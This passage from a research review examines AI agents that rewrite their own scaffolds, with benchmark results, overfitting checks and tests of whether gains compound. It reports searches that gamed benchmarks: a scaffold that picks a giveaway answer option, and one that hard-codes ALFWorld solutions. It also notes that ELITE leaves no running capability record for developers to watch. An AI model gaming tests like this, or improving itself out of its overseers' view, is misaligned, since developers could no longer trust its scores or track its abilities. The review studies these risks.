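SICA improved little in a second experiment, on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. The o3-mini model alone scored 87 percent on the mathematics and 79 percent on the science, while the starting agent averaged 76 percent across both. In many runs the main agent just passed the question to o3-mini. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the reasoning aids SICA added interrupted a model that already reasoned well. A new file editor couldn't help, because these questions don't involve editing files.

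The 15 rounds cost about $7,000 in model fees. Across the 16 versions of the agent, including the original, each problem cost about $2 per version on average. At that price, running every version on the 100 problems from the two public coding benchmarks would cost roughly $3,200. That excludes two further sets of problems that Robeyns and colleagues made.

SICA always built on its best version so far. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), by Jenny Zhang and colleagues, keeps an archive of past versions and can branch from older ones too, using benchmark scores to guide the choice. A version with a middling score may contain an idea that helps only after another edit, and a search that always continues from the best version would lose it. The system is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (2003), a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite will help.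 The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on tests instead of proof.

Its successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, scores each version by how well its descendants perform, because an agent that codes well doesn't always produce descendants that do. Ren and colleagues re-ran both systems in 2026 with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. From a starting score of 60.0 percent, the Darwin machine reached 86.7 percent for about $45, and the Huxley machine reached 88.3 percent for about $30, with scores averaged over three runs. Hyperagents, another 2026 system, also lets the agent edit the code that proposes the edits.

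Live-SWE-agent (2025), by Chunqiu Steven Xia and colleagues, starts with a minimal scaffold and builds helper tools during a task to suit the software it is repairing, with no separate improvement phase. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare building tools this way to a model thinking longer about one question, rather than being permanently changed by training. Under the stricter definition of scaffold self-modification, such a tool counts only if the agent keeps it for later tasks.

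### Giving the improver more to read

In the Darwin and Huxley machines, the improver bases each edit on the log of a single failed task, so it can easily mistake a one-off failure for a general weakness. Two systems from 2026 address this problem in different ways.

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives the coding agent that rewrites the scaffold access to the code, scores and full logs of every earlier version. These are stored in ordinary folders, which the agent searches with standard command-line tools. Testing one version can produce up to 10 million tokens of records, far more than a model can take in at once, so the agent has to choose which files to open. In a run on coding tasks, it read a median of 82 files per round, split almost evenly between old scaffold code and logs.

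Lee and colleagues tested whether the logs helped by withholding them in one experiment on sorting texts into categories. When the improver had only the code and scores of earlier versions, its best version reached 41.3 percent accuracy. Adding summaries written by a model didn't help (38.7 percent). With the raw logs, the best version reached 56.7 percent. The improver can see from a score that a version failed, and it can often infer why from the logs.

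The improver in all these experiments was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6. Meta-Harness improved scaffolds for three kinds of work:

- **Sorting texts.** The model was GPT-OSS-120B, and the material included legal cases and chemical reactions. After trying 40 versions, the system chose one that scored 48.6 percent on test questions, against 40.9 percent for the best hand-designed scaffold, Agentic Context Engineering.
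- **Olympiad mathematics.** The scaffold looks up solved problems that resemble the new one. A search through 109 versions produced one that raised the average score of five models from 34.1 to 38.8 percent.
- **Command-line work.** On TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 difficult tasks, the search started from strong public scaffolds, including one called Terminus-KIRA. With Claude Opus 4.6, the new scaffold scored 76.4 percent against Terminus-KIRA's 74.7. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, it scored 37.6 percent against 33.7.

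A search took a few hours. Lee and colleagues don't give a dollar cost.

The log of one TerminalBench-2 search shows how the improver arrived at its best edit. Terminus-KIRA scored 64.4 percent in this run, ten points below its leaderboard score, so the scores in the log are comparable only with each other. The first two versions each fixed a plausible bug and also added a prompt telling the agent to clean up after itself. They scored 58.9 and 57.8 percent. The improver noticed that both versions had the new prompt, and concluded that the agent was deleting files it still needed. It then tried bug fixes with the original prompt, which raised the score to 63.3 percent. Three more versions also scored below Terminus-KIRA.

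For the seventh version, the improver left the existing scaffold code unchanged and added one step. Before the model's first turn, the new scaffold runs one shell command that lists the working directory, the installed programming languages and package managers, and the available memory, then adds the list to the initial prompt. Without this list, an agent typically spends its first two to four turns finding out what is on the machine. The change takes about 80 lines of code and produced the best version of the run. The new scaffold did better than Terminus-KIRA on 7 of the 89 tasks, mostly ones that need specialized software such as chess engines or bioinformatics libraries.

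Strictly speaking, Meta-Harness isn't self-modification, because Claude Code edits a scaffold other than its own. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) makes this point and presents a rival system in which one model both does the tasks and edits the scaffold. But that system also trains the model, so its gains don't come from the scaffold alone. Meta-Harness was also not fully automatic, because people wrote the instructions on what the improver may change and what it should aim for. Lee and colleagues found that refining those instructions affected the search more than running it for longer.

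The Mendel Gödel Machine builds on the Huxley machine by adding two kinds of edit based on comparing logs. In one, the improver compares the same agent's attempts at two different tasks to look for a shared weakness. In the other, it compares attempts at the same task by two agents from different branches to look for what one did better. Both use logs the system already has, so they need no extra testing.

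Liu and colleagues explain the advantage with a simple model. Suppose a scaffold has L parts, each of which either works or doesn't, and a task needs k of them. If the agent fails one task, any of those k parts could be at fault. If it fails two tasks for the same reason, the faulty part must be one that both tasks need, and on average the number of such parts is

1 + (k − 1)² / (L − 1)

With the values used in the simulation, L = 100 and k = 5, this comes to 1 + 16/99, or about 1.2 suspects, compared with 5 after a single failure. The argument holds only if the two failures have a common cause and the model can use the comparison, neither of which is certain in practice.

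The experiments used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open-weight model. Each search produced 24 new versions and tested them with only 200 task attempts in total. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 68.3 to 78.3 percent in 96 hours on eight H100 graphics processors. On 60 exercises from Polyglot, a benchmark of short programs in six languages, it rose from 50.8 to 93.2 percent in 40 hours. With the same model and budget, the Huxley machine reached 73.3 percent on the SWE-bench tasks and 77.9 percent on the Polyglot exercises.

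One edit changed an agent's working method. In one branch of the Polyglot search, the agent had come to treat a program's tests as strict requirements, noting the exact function names, expected values and error messages before writing any code. This version solved an exercise about chess queens that other branches had failed. The improver compared its log with a failing agent's log and wrote the same procedure into the failing agent's scaffold. The resulting version also solved the exercise.

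### Improving without a score

In November 2026 Ren and colleagues published ELITE, the method that raised their coding agent's score on SWE-bench Pro from 60.0 to 85.6 percent. ELITE's improver chooses what to keep by reading code, and it never receives the number of tasks a new version solves.

In each round, the model reads the agent's source code and a short history of past changes, then writes seven proposals, each naming a limitation of the agent and a way to fix it. The agent carries out each proposal on a separate, fresh copy of the current version. Scripts reject any copy that won't run, lacks a required interface or touches files it shouldn't. The model then checks which of the remaining changes complement, duplicate or contradict one another, picks a few that fit together, and rewrites them as one new version. This replaces the current version only if it passes a stricter set of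 checks, including a trial of its tools.

Each run of ten rounds with DeepSeek-V4-Flash cost about $8 and took about five hours. The final score averaged 85.6 percent over three runs, close to the Darwin machine's 86.7 percent and the Huxley machine's 88.3 percent. Each of those machines made at least 800 task attempts to reach its score. With Qwen-3.7-Plus instead, the score rose from 33.3 to 45.6 percent for about $20.

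An edit to the agent's shell tool illustrates the merging step. The original tool didn't report a command's exit code, which indicates whether the command succeeded, so a command that failed without printing anything looked the same as one that worked. The tool also timed out on very long output. One trial version added the exit code and another fixed the timeout. The merged version did both. When a command printed 100,000 lines and then failed with exit code 7, the merged version returned every line and the code.

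In the Qwen run, the merging step also narrowed a bad proposal to let the file editor replace the closest match when it couldn't find the exact text. In a small check afterward, Ren and colleagues had the proposed version change a setting called `timeout_s`, which didn't exist, and it overwrote `timeout_ms` instead. The merged version ignores only differences in trailing spaces, so it rejected the edit.

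Reading code alone was not enough, however. When Ren and colleagues removed the scripts that check whether a version runs, the average final score was 59.4 percent, slightly below the agent's starting score. They also tried a variant that tested all seven trial versions on 30 of the tasks in every round and kept the highest-scoring one. It reached 91.7 percent in its single run, so test scores still help on the tasks they come from, though this variant did worse than ELITE on two other benchmarks.

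ELITE also matters for safety policy because it leaves no running record of the agent's ability. A loop that tests every version produces such a record, which a developer could watch for a sudden rise. Ren and colleagues learned how much their agent had improved only because they tested it afterward.

### What the size of the gain depends on

The table gives the main coding results, all with the model's weights unchanged. The version counts for the Darwin and Huxley machines are estimates based on the reported edits per hour.

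| System | Model | Tasks | Score before and after (%) | Versions tried | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with o3-mini | 50 from SWE-bench Verified | 17 → 53 | 15 | about $7,000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, 2026 re-run | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60 from SWE-bench Pro | 60.0 → 86.7 | about 25 | $45; 43 hours |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine, 2026 re-run | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60 from SWE-bench Pro | 60.0 → 88.3 | about 59 | $30; 16 hours |
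| Meta-Harness | Claude Opus 4.6 | 89 from TerminalBench-2 | 74.7 → 76.4 | 10 rounds in the logged run | a few hours |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 60 from SWE-bench Verified | 68.3 → 78.3 | 24 | 96 hours on eight H100s |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 60 from Polyglot | 50.8 → 93.2 | 24 | 40 hours on eight H100s |
| ELITE | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60 from SWE-bench Pro | 60.0 → 85.6 | 48 trial and 7 merged, in one run | $8; 5 hours |

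How much an agent gains seems to depend heavily on the quality of its starting scaffold. ELITE's first agent had only a shell tool and an editor that rewrote whole files. Ren and colleagues later tested the seven trial versions from the first successful round. Six of them, each with a different single improvement, scored between 76.7 and 83.3 percent, and the seventh scored 3.3 percent. Each of the six edits added at least 17 points, so the original agent was probably missing something basic. The same method added less to mini-swe-agent, an established public scaffold, whose score with Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 71.7 to 83.3 percent. Meta-Harness, which started from one of the best scaffolds on a competitive leaderboard, added 1.7 points with Opus 4.6.

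These comparisons mix different models and benchmarks, and an agent that already solves three-quarters of its tasks has less room to improve. Still, an AI company's internal scaffolds are probably more like the tuned ones than the crude ones, so a jump from 60 to 85 percent better indicates what a crude scaffold can gain than what a leading developer should expect from its own.

The sets of tasks are also small. Each of the 60 tasks is worth 1.7 points, so the Mendel machine leads the Huxley machine on SWE-bench Verified by only three tasks. If the 60 tasks are a random sample of a larger pool, a score near 60 percent has a standard error of about 6 points (√(0.6 × 0.4 / 60) ≈ 0.063). An error of that size makes the ranking of the systems uncertain, but it is too small to explain a rise of 25 points. Liu and colleagues' results suggest this kind of noise. When they removed the edits that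 compare branches, the Mendel machine scored 74.6 percent on Polyglot, lower than the Huxley machine, which has neither of the new kinds of edit. However, ELITE's three runs with DeepSeek agreed closely, at 85.0, 85.0 and 86.7 percent.

Most of these systems were also scored on the same tasks they used for their search, which is another reason for caution. ELITE is the exception in the table.

The model has to be good enough to diagnose its own failures, as STOP's results with weaker models already suggested. Liu and colleagues repeated their SWE-bench Verified experiment with Qwen3-Coder-Next, a larger model specialized for coding but weaker at general reasoning. Its score rose from 33.3 to 41.7 percent, while the smaller model had reached 78.3 percent. They conclude that finding the right thing to change takes reasoning more than coding skill. Their evidence is weaker than they suggest,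 because the coding model started 35 points lower and its gain of 8.4 points is close to the other model's 10.

Lee and colleagues think their approach became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents got much better. They left the diagnosis and the choice of edits to the agent, so that a stronger agent would improve the search without any change to the method. If this works, each new model a developer releases will also be better at improving the scaffolds already in use.

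## Do the gains hold on new tasks and at equal cost?

A higher score after a search can mislead in two ways. The search may have fitted the scaffold to the tasks used to select it, in which case the gain shrinks or disappears on other tasks. Or the original agent might have done just as well if it had used the same amount of computing to try each task several times. Both possibilities matter for a safety threshold, because memorizing a benchmark doesn't make an agent better at AI research, and evaluators could have found a gain from extra attempts by allowing the original agent more of them.

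### Scaffolds fitted to their tasks

*Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case in LiveMath, a multiple-choice test of research-level mathematics. In 21 of the 35 questions used for the search, one option stated that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proven. The option with this wording was the right answer all 21 times. All three search methods the researchers ran found the pattern. One produced code that looks for the wording, another made the option a default choice, and the third added an instruction to pick it without solving the problem.

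In another case, the new scaffold never called the language model. The task was ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent finds objects and heats, cools or cleans them. For the smallest model, Meta-Harness produced a 503-line program with a table of where 47 kinds of object usually are and a fixed procedure for each chore. The score rose from 0 to 100 percent.

The usual safeguard is to check the result on held-out tasks, which researchers keep out of the improvement process. Ding and colleagues made this check for 15 combinations of model, benchmark and search method, not counting those on ALFWorld. The gain on held-out tasks was smaller than the gain on the tasks used in the search in 13 of the combinations, and less than half as large in 8. In 4, the new scaffold did worse than the original. Held-out tasks can also share the flaw that the search exploited. On new LiveMath questions,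 one evolved scaffold correctly answered all 53 that contained the giveaway option, but only 22 of the other 71.

*Verify Smarter, Evolve Further* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results with three established coding scaffolds, four benchmarks and the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Scaffolds produced by two existing search methods, Self-Harness and Meta-Harness, scored below the starting scaffold on held-out tasks in 12 of 24 cases. The paper's own method tests each edit on the tasks it should affect and keeps the edit only if the logs show that it caused the improvement. This method never lowered the score, though it left the score unchanged in 5 of 12 cases. It raised the averages for the three scaffolds by 3 to 6 points.

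### RRSI

*RRSI* (Regularized Recursive Self-Improvement; Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) treats the problem as overfitting, in which a statistical model fits its training data too closely. Statisticians limit overfitting with regularization, which penalizes complexity, and RRSI applies the same idea to scaffolds. The improver may edit any part of the scaffold, but it can't change much at once, and an edit is kept only if it meets several conditions.

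The number of separate edits allowed in one candidate version falls as the search goes on:

bₜ = b_min + (b_max − b_min) · ½(1 + cos(πt/T))

Here t is the current round, T is the total number of rounds, and the result is rounded to a whole number. In the coding search, the limit fell from four edits to one over 20 rounds. Early candidates could therefore combine changes that only work together. By the end, each candidate tested a single change, which made its effect easier to see. The improver also read a record of every earlier edit and its result. If three rounds brought no real progress, one of the two candidates in each round had to edit a part of the scaffold that the search hadn't yet touched.

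Before a candidate runs, a separate model reads the changed code and rejects any that contains task names, answers or anything else specific to the benchmark. To allow for luck in the scores, Xia and colleagues also ran the unchanged scaffold repeatedly and found that its coding score could vary by about 3 passes in 178 runs. They rejected any candidate whose score fell further than this below the best so far.

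A candidate with a gain larger than the noise may use more tokens, up to a limit:

ΔC ≤ β₀ + β₁ · ΔS

ΔC is the relative increase in tokens and ΔS is the increase in score. For coding, the limit is 10 percent more tokens plus 25 percent for each additional pass, so a gain of seven passes allows 10 + 7 × 25 = 185 percent more. If a coding candidate's gain is within the noise, it can be accepted only if it saves tokens or adds a type of component that no accepted edit has used. When edits to some part of the scaffold have brought no gain for four or five rounds, RRSI also gives that part to the improver as a target for deletion.

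Two candidates from the first coding round each added a reminder for the agent to check its work before finishing and advice on handling long-running jobs. One gained seven passes and was kept. The other gained three, which could have been luck, and used 26 percent more tokens, so it failed the selection rule.

Xia and colleagues ran one search in each of three fields, with Claude Opus 4.8 both doing the tasks and proposing the edits. They then tested the final scaffolds, unchanged, on five benchmarks the searches had not used.

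| Field | Benchmark | Used in the search? | Before | After | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Yes | 74.2 | 80.2 | 6.0 (4.3 to 9.3) |
| Coding | SWE-bench Verified | No | 82.0 | 83.8 | 1.8 (1.1 to 4.0) |
| Office work | Harvey LAB, 120 legal tasks | Yes | 89.4 | 90.5 | 1.1 (0.8 to 2.1) |
| Office work | Harvey LAB, 40 other legal tasks | No | 86.9 | 89.2 | 2.3 (0.9 to 3.8) |
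| Office work | JobBench | No | 36.0 | 40.7 | 4.7 (2.9 to 7.4) |
| Office work | GDPval | No | 48.8 | 52.3 | 3.5 (1.8 to 6.9) |
| Office work | APEX-Agents | No | 34.2 | 37.9 | 3.7 (1.4 to 7.5) |
| Engineering | EngDesign | Yes | 50.0 | 54.9 | 4.9 (1.8 to 9.8) |
| Engineering | Frontier-Eng | No | 17.7 | 22.0 | 4.3 (1.1 to 12.1) |

The share of a gain that carries over to new tasks varies. RRSI's largest gain came from a coding search with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised the Terminal-Bench score by 14.1 points, from 64.6 to 78.7. The same scaffold added 2.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, so about a sixth of the gain carried over, compared with just under a third in the separate coding search with Opus. In office work, the unseen benchmarks improved more than the legal tasks did, probably because the agent already scored 89 on the legal tasks.

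The restrictions do seem to be what helped. Meta-Harness started from the same scaffold as RRSI, with the same number of candidates, and gained 3.6 points on the legal tasks, more than three times RRSI's gain. But it gained only 0.9 points on average across the three unseen office benchmarks, compared with RRSI's 3.9, and two other methods ended below their starting scores. Meta-Harness added a 730-word work method that largely restated the legal benchmark's scoring rules. RRSI kept four edits from 32 candidates, including checks that read the finished file back and report what is missing. When Xia and colleagues repeated the whole search, the average on the unseen office benchmarks was almost the same (43.7, compared with 43.6 the first time).

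They also tested whether a scaffold helps a model that wasn't used in the search. The smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored 14.6 percent on Terminal-Bench with the scaffold evolved for Gemini 3.5 Flash, up from 11.2 percent. This is weak evidence because the gain is only about three tasks out of 89, and the search had used the same tasks. Xia and colleagues didn't test whether a scaffold evolved on one programming language helps with another. Some edits, such as SICA's symbol finder, might not work for languages other than Python.

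### The same budget spent on more attempts

On the legal tasks, RRSI's final scaffold for office work used 55 percent more tokens per attempt than the original (2.42 million, up from 1.56 million). Xia and colleagues acknowledge that test-time compute accounts for part of the gain, but they did not measure how well the original agent would have done with the extra tokens.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) made that kind of comparison on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Each method got five attempts per task and started from a scaffold with only a command-line tool. The table shows average scores for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, over two runs. Without tests, the agent had to submit one answer without knowing whether it was right. With tests, a task counted as solved if any of the five attempts passed.

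| Use of the five attempts | Score without tests (%) | Score with tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original scaffold, one attempt only | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Independent attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Each attempt builds on the last | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| Evolve one scaffold for all tasks | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| Rewrite the scaffold separately for each task | 71.8 | 85.6 |

Evolving a shared scaffold came last among the four methods in both columns. Without tests to guide the search, it made the agents slightly worse, and GPT-5.4 fell from 75.3 to 69.7 percent. With tests, most of the apparent improvement came from having five attempts, since the average single attempt during the evolution succeeded 69.7 percent of the time, only 2 points above the original scaffold.

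Wang and colleagues then evolved a scaffold on 45 tasks, used 10 more to choose the best version, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score across the three models was 63.2 percent both before and after evolution. But with only 34 tasks, the test could easily have missed a gain of a few points.

Their comparison has other limits. It includes only one method for evolving a shared scaffold, Agentic Harness Engineering, with its search for existing scaffolds switched off. Its budget of five versions is also small, since others have tried 25 or even 100. But doubling the budget to ten with Opus 4.6 gave a similar result. Without tests, the evolved scaffold scored 71.9 percent and independent attempts 73.6. Wang and colleagues also didn't count writing the edits toward the budget, which favored scaffold evolution.

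Two other papers reach similar conclusions. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) compares scaffolds for finding new solutions to open-ended problems. For any given model, no scaffold beat a simple chain of repeated attempts on every problem, and for any given problem, none beat it with every model. *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts Wang and colleagues' result and concludes that evolving a scaffold is worthwhile only if the search costs far less than testing a whole population of candidates.

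Wang and colleagues found the opposite in long games. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of visual games whose rules the player has to discover. When Claude Opus 4.8 could write itself notes, skills and tools during a game, its score rose from 43.3 to 77.5, with the same limit of 2,000 moves. GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 21.1 to 38.2. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra with only notes had cleared one of six levels after 1,415 moves. When it could also write tools, including one for matching symbols, it cleared all six in 256 moves. On five strategy and simulation games from another benchmark, EdgeBench, Opus 4.8 gained 6.4 points and GPT-5.4 gained 3.9.

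The ARC-AGI-3 budgets were equal only in the number of moves allowed, because the limit didn't cover the computing spent on thinking or writing tools. The agents also built a separate scaffold for each game, which is self-modification in the stricter sense only if they keep that scaffold for later games. Still, the results suggest that scaffold changes help most in long, unfamiliar tasks with frequent feedback. Wang and colleagues suspect that scaffold changes add little on Terminal-Bench because a command line and a basic prompt are already enough for most of the tasks a model can solve.

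### Two ways to spend 4,800 runs

A search that tests 80 versions of a scaffold on 60 tasks uses 80 × 60 = 4,800 runs. Xu and colleagues also list 4,800 as the maximum for Self-Harness in their comparison, so that many runs isn't extreme.

Suppose the original agent has a 90 percent chance of solving each of 30 tasks, a 50 percent chance on each of another 18, and no chance on the remaining 12. If it attempts each task once, it solves 30 × 0.9 + 18 × 0.5 = 36 of the 60 tasks on average, or 60 percent.

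Now suppose that none of the 80 versions is any better or worse than the original. Their scores will still differ by luck, with a standard deviation of

√(30 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 18 × 0.5 × 0.5) = √7.2 ≈ 2.7 tasks

The luckiest of 80 such versions will typically solve about 42 tasks, or 70 percent. A search that has found no real improvement can therefore show a gain of 10 points, which disappears on the next set of tasks.

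Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) observed this effect in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. Automated searches selected scaffolds on one year's questions from a mathematics competition, and accuracy fell by more than 10 percent on the next year's. Asking the model several times and taking the most common answer lost only about 5 percent, and beat every scaffold from those searches on the new questions. When Gideoni and colleagues re-tested the most promising scaffolds more thoroughly before choosing, they found one about as good as a vote among ten answers.

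With the same 4,800 runs, the original agent could try each of the 60 tasks 80 times. If tests can identify a correct solution, the agent would almost certainly solve the 30 easier tasks and the 18 middling ones, for a score of 80 percent. With five attempts per task, or 300 runs, its expected score would be about 79 percent. It can't solve the other 12 tasks however many times it tries, so an evolved scaffold that solved some of them would provide a gain that repeated attempts can't.

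Extra attempts help much less without tests, because the agent has to guess which answer is right. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, five independent attempts added 14 points with tests and 4 without.

The comparison also changes if the agent will do many tasks, because a developer runs the search once but has to run extra attempts on every task. If a new scaffold made one attempt as good as five, it would save four runs per task and make up for the search's 4,800 runs after 4,800 / 4 = 1,200 tasks. An AI company's internal agents could complete that many tasks quickly, so for such a company it matters more whether the gain holds on new tasks.

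### What is left of a headline gain

Ding and colleagues estimated how much of an evolved scaffold's gain came from benchmark-specific shortcuts and how much from extra computing. They gave the original scaffold as much computing as the evolved one used, and separately switched off every shortcut they could find in the evolved scaffold. In the 21 combinations with a statistically significant gain, shortcuts accounted for 54 percent of it on average and extra computing for 14 percent. That leaves 32 percent, or about 8 points of a reported 25-point gain.

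Even the 32 percent is an upper limit, because some shortcuts may have gone undetected. The results behind this average also vary widely. Thirteen of the 21 combinations used LiveMath or ALFWorld, where shortcuts were easy to find. On SWE-bench Verified, which is closer to the coding results that developers report, about 90 percent of the gain remained. But two of the five scaffolds behind that figure did worse than the original on held-out tasks, even though neither had detected shortcuts or benefited from extra computing.

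It is therefore reasonable to expect a strong model with a competent scaffold to gain zero to five points on unfamiliar tasks. The lower end comes from Wang and colleagues' held-out test and the upper end from RRSI, whose gains might shrink further at equal cost. An agent that starts with crude tools can probably keep a larger gain. ELITE's large gain can't come from selecting lucky versions, because Ren and colleagues didn't use task scores to choose its edits. AI research may be another exception because it is long, unfamiliar work with measurable results along the way, which makes it more like the games than like Terminal-Bench.

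## Do the improvements compound?

An agent that solves more problems than before (a task gain) hasn't necessarily become better at improving itself. Gains are recursive only when the improver produces better successors than it used to (an improver gain).

The difference shows up over several rounds. Suppose an agent scores 40 percent, and its first round of self-modification adds 10 points. If each later round adds half as much as the one before, the total gain approaches

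10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 10 / (1 − ½) = 20 points

and the agent never passes 60 percent, however long it runs. If every round adds 10 points, the agent reaches 100 percent after six rounds, and only the end of the scale stops it. A developer who tests the agent after two rounds has already seen 15 of the 20 points in the halving case, so a small safety margin covers the rest. In the steady case, the same test says little about the agent a month later.

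Steady gains are hard to sustain because the easy improvements usually come first. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a theoretical model of AI development, compares how much a more capable AI raises research productivity with how much harder further improvement becomes as capability rises. In the halving example, the improver would have to double its productivity every round to keep adding 10 points.

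### Testing the improver

The direct test gives the old and the new improver identical copies of one starting agent and the same budget, then compares the agents they produce on held-out tasks. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, call this a swap test. If g(s, I) is the average gain that improver I brings to starting agent s on a fixed budget, an improver gain means

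g(s, I_new) > g(s, I_old)

with the same s on both sides.

An ordinary run doesn't provide this comparison, because the agent and the improver change together. Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with two agents that both score zero. Any improver adds 0.1 to agent A and 0.8 to agent B. If a run pairs the old improver with A and the new one with B, the new improver looks far better although the two are equally good. An improver can also get better while its gains shrink, because an agent near the top of its benchmark has little room left to improve.

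Researchers have often assumed that coding agents with higher coding scores are also better at improving themselves. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) relies on this assumption, but its successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, abandoned it as unreliable.

Few researchers run the swap test. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies, published up to mid-October 2026, that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of these, 26 claim a better improver and 23 report some related comparison, but only 4 compare an earlier and a later improver from identical starts on matched budgets. Another 7 run the whole loop twice, once with a changing improver and once with a frozen one. That design can show that letting the improver change leads to better results over a run, but not that the later improver is better at the same job, because the two improvers are soon working on different agents.

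The updated improver outperformed the original in three of the four swap tests. In the fourth, STOP, the result depended on the model. One of the three was a test of MetaRSI, which Tan, Sun and colleagues describe in *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* (2026). Starting from the same released version, the updated improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9. But MetaRSI can change training data and weights as well as the scaffold, so this result doesn't show what scaffold changes would do alone.

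### Most of the gain comes early

Published runs look more like the halving example than the steady one, and in some the gains shrink even faster. In *CoEvoBench*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave five frontier models 24 hours and four graphics processors to improve a small agent, and let them change both its weights and its scaffold. In the runs that improved the agent, the first version submitted for scoring typically brought about three-quarters of the total gain. The first gain was also the largest in 25 of the 28 improving runs in which an audit found no cheating.

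If gains shrink by a constant factor and the first gain is three-quarters of the total, each gain is a quarter of the one before. A first gain of ten points would then lead to a total gain of only about 13. The longest run tried 16 versions, and after some quick early gains, only two more versions set a new best. Both came from revising the scaffold and then retraining the model to suit it.

Chen and colleagues found a similar decline in ECG-RSI, which revises its own data pipeline for training medical models. It gained an average of 13.07, 3.01 and 0.38 points on seven outside benchmarks in successive rounds. Gains can also reverse. Another system, DataFoundry, did best after two rounds, and a third lowered its finance score from 66.1 to 58.3.

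These results are weaker evidence against compounding than they look. Xiao and colleagues started with agents that scored close to zero, so the first version could fix basic faults that no later version could fix again. The model directing the improvements also stayed the same throughout each run, even as the agent got better, so the results don't show what a better improver would have achieved.

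### Making the improver editable

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests that possibility with frozen weights. It combines the agent that does the tasks and the "meta agent" that edits it into a single program. The meta agent can rewrite any part of that program, including itself.

In each run, the system worked for 100 rounds on two unrelated jobs. One was predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The other was writing reward functions, the scoring rules used to train a simulated four-legged robot. On held-out tasks, the median score over five runs rose from 0 to 0.710 for paper review and from 0.060 to 0.372 for robotics. With the meta agent frozen in its original form, the medians were 0 for paper review and 0.213 for robotics.

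Zhang and colleagues then moved the evolved agents to a field they hadn't worked in, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They froze each meta agent and gave it 50 rounds to produce a better grader.

| Carried over from the earlier runs | Median gain in grading accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.130) |
| Task agent only | 0.100 (0.0 to 0.560) |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 (0.550 to 0.660) |
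| Both | 0.630 (0.540 to 0.630) |

The "nothing" and "meta agent only" rows amount to a swap test, since both start from the same task agent and allow the same number of rounds. Chen and colleagues had objected that the transfer experiment moved both agents together, but the November 2026 version of *Hyperagents* separates them. The meta agent did get better, and the improvement carried over to a new field.

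The evolved meta agents had written code to track scores across versions and built a memory for diagnoses and plans. In one entry, an agent noted that version 55 judged papers most accurately but rejected too many, while version 64 was better balanced, and proposed combining the two. Notes like these are useful in almost any field, which probably explains why the improvements transferred.

The size of the gain needs some discounting, though, because the starting grader scored zero for not putting its answers in the required format, and an improver could gain a lot by fixing the format. When the transferred meta agent started from ProofAutoGrader, a competent human-designed grader, it raised accuracy on the full benchmark from 0.561 to 0.601, a gain similar to what other searches have added to good scaffolds.

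In a longer experiment that tested for compounding more directly, Zhang and colleagues let the system edit everything for 200 rounds. Runs that began with the evolved agents reached 0.640, and runs that began from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. If the earlier improvements had compounded, the head start should have grown, but it nearly disappeared. Zhang and colleagues point out that gains get harder to make at higher scores, so a ceiling on this task may have hidden some of the difference. They still see potential for compounding, but write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

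### Eight days of AI research

AIDE² is closer to what the safety thresholds are about, because the agents it improves do AI research. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues built it at the company Weco AI and describe it in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026). It has two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives code and a measure of the code's quality, and edits the code until the agent has spent a fixed amount of money. The tasks include training models and building scaffolds for other agents. In the outer loop, a second agent reads the results and rewrites the research agent. The system keeps a rewrite only if it beats the best version so far on data the research agent never sees.

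The system ran unattended for eight days. It tried 99 rewrites and kept seven, raising the research agent's score from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years scored 0.749.

Seven successive improvements are weaker evidence than they seem. Chen and colleagues calculate that a simple loop with noisy scores will accept about four of 99 proposals on average, even if none is better than the original. Of two more runs of AIDE², one kept two rewrites and the other kept four. The stronger evidence comes from four benchmarks that were not used in the search, where the final agent equaled or beat the human-built one. One of them was weather forecasting, which was unlike any task in the search.

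The final agent divides its attempts among five strategies, whereas the original always built on its best solution so far. It also keeps its prompts short, while the original's grew with every attempt. On two of the benchmarks, its typical prompt was about one-fiftieth as long, which left more of the budget for further attempts.

All of these are gains in task performance. Each accepted version became the starting point for the outer loop's next edit, but the human-built agent did the editing for all eight days. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran a swap test, which they call an ignition test. Each of the six runs lasted 50 steps and started from version 47 of the research agent, the best found in the first half of the search. Version 47 also served as the improver in three runs, and the human-built agent did so in the other three.

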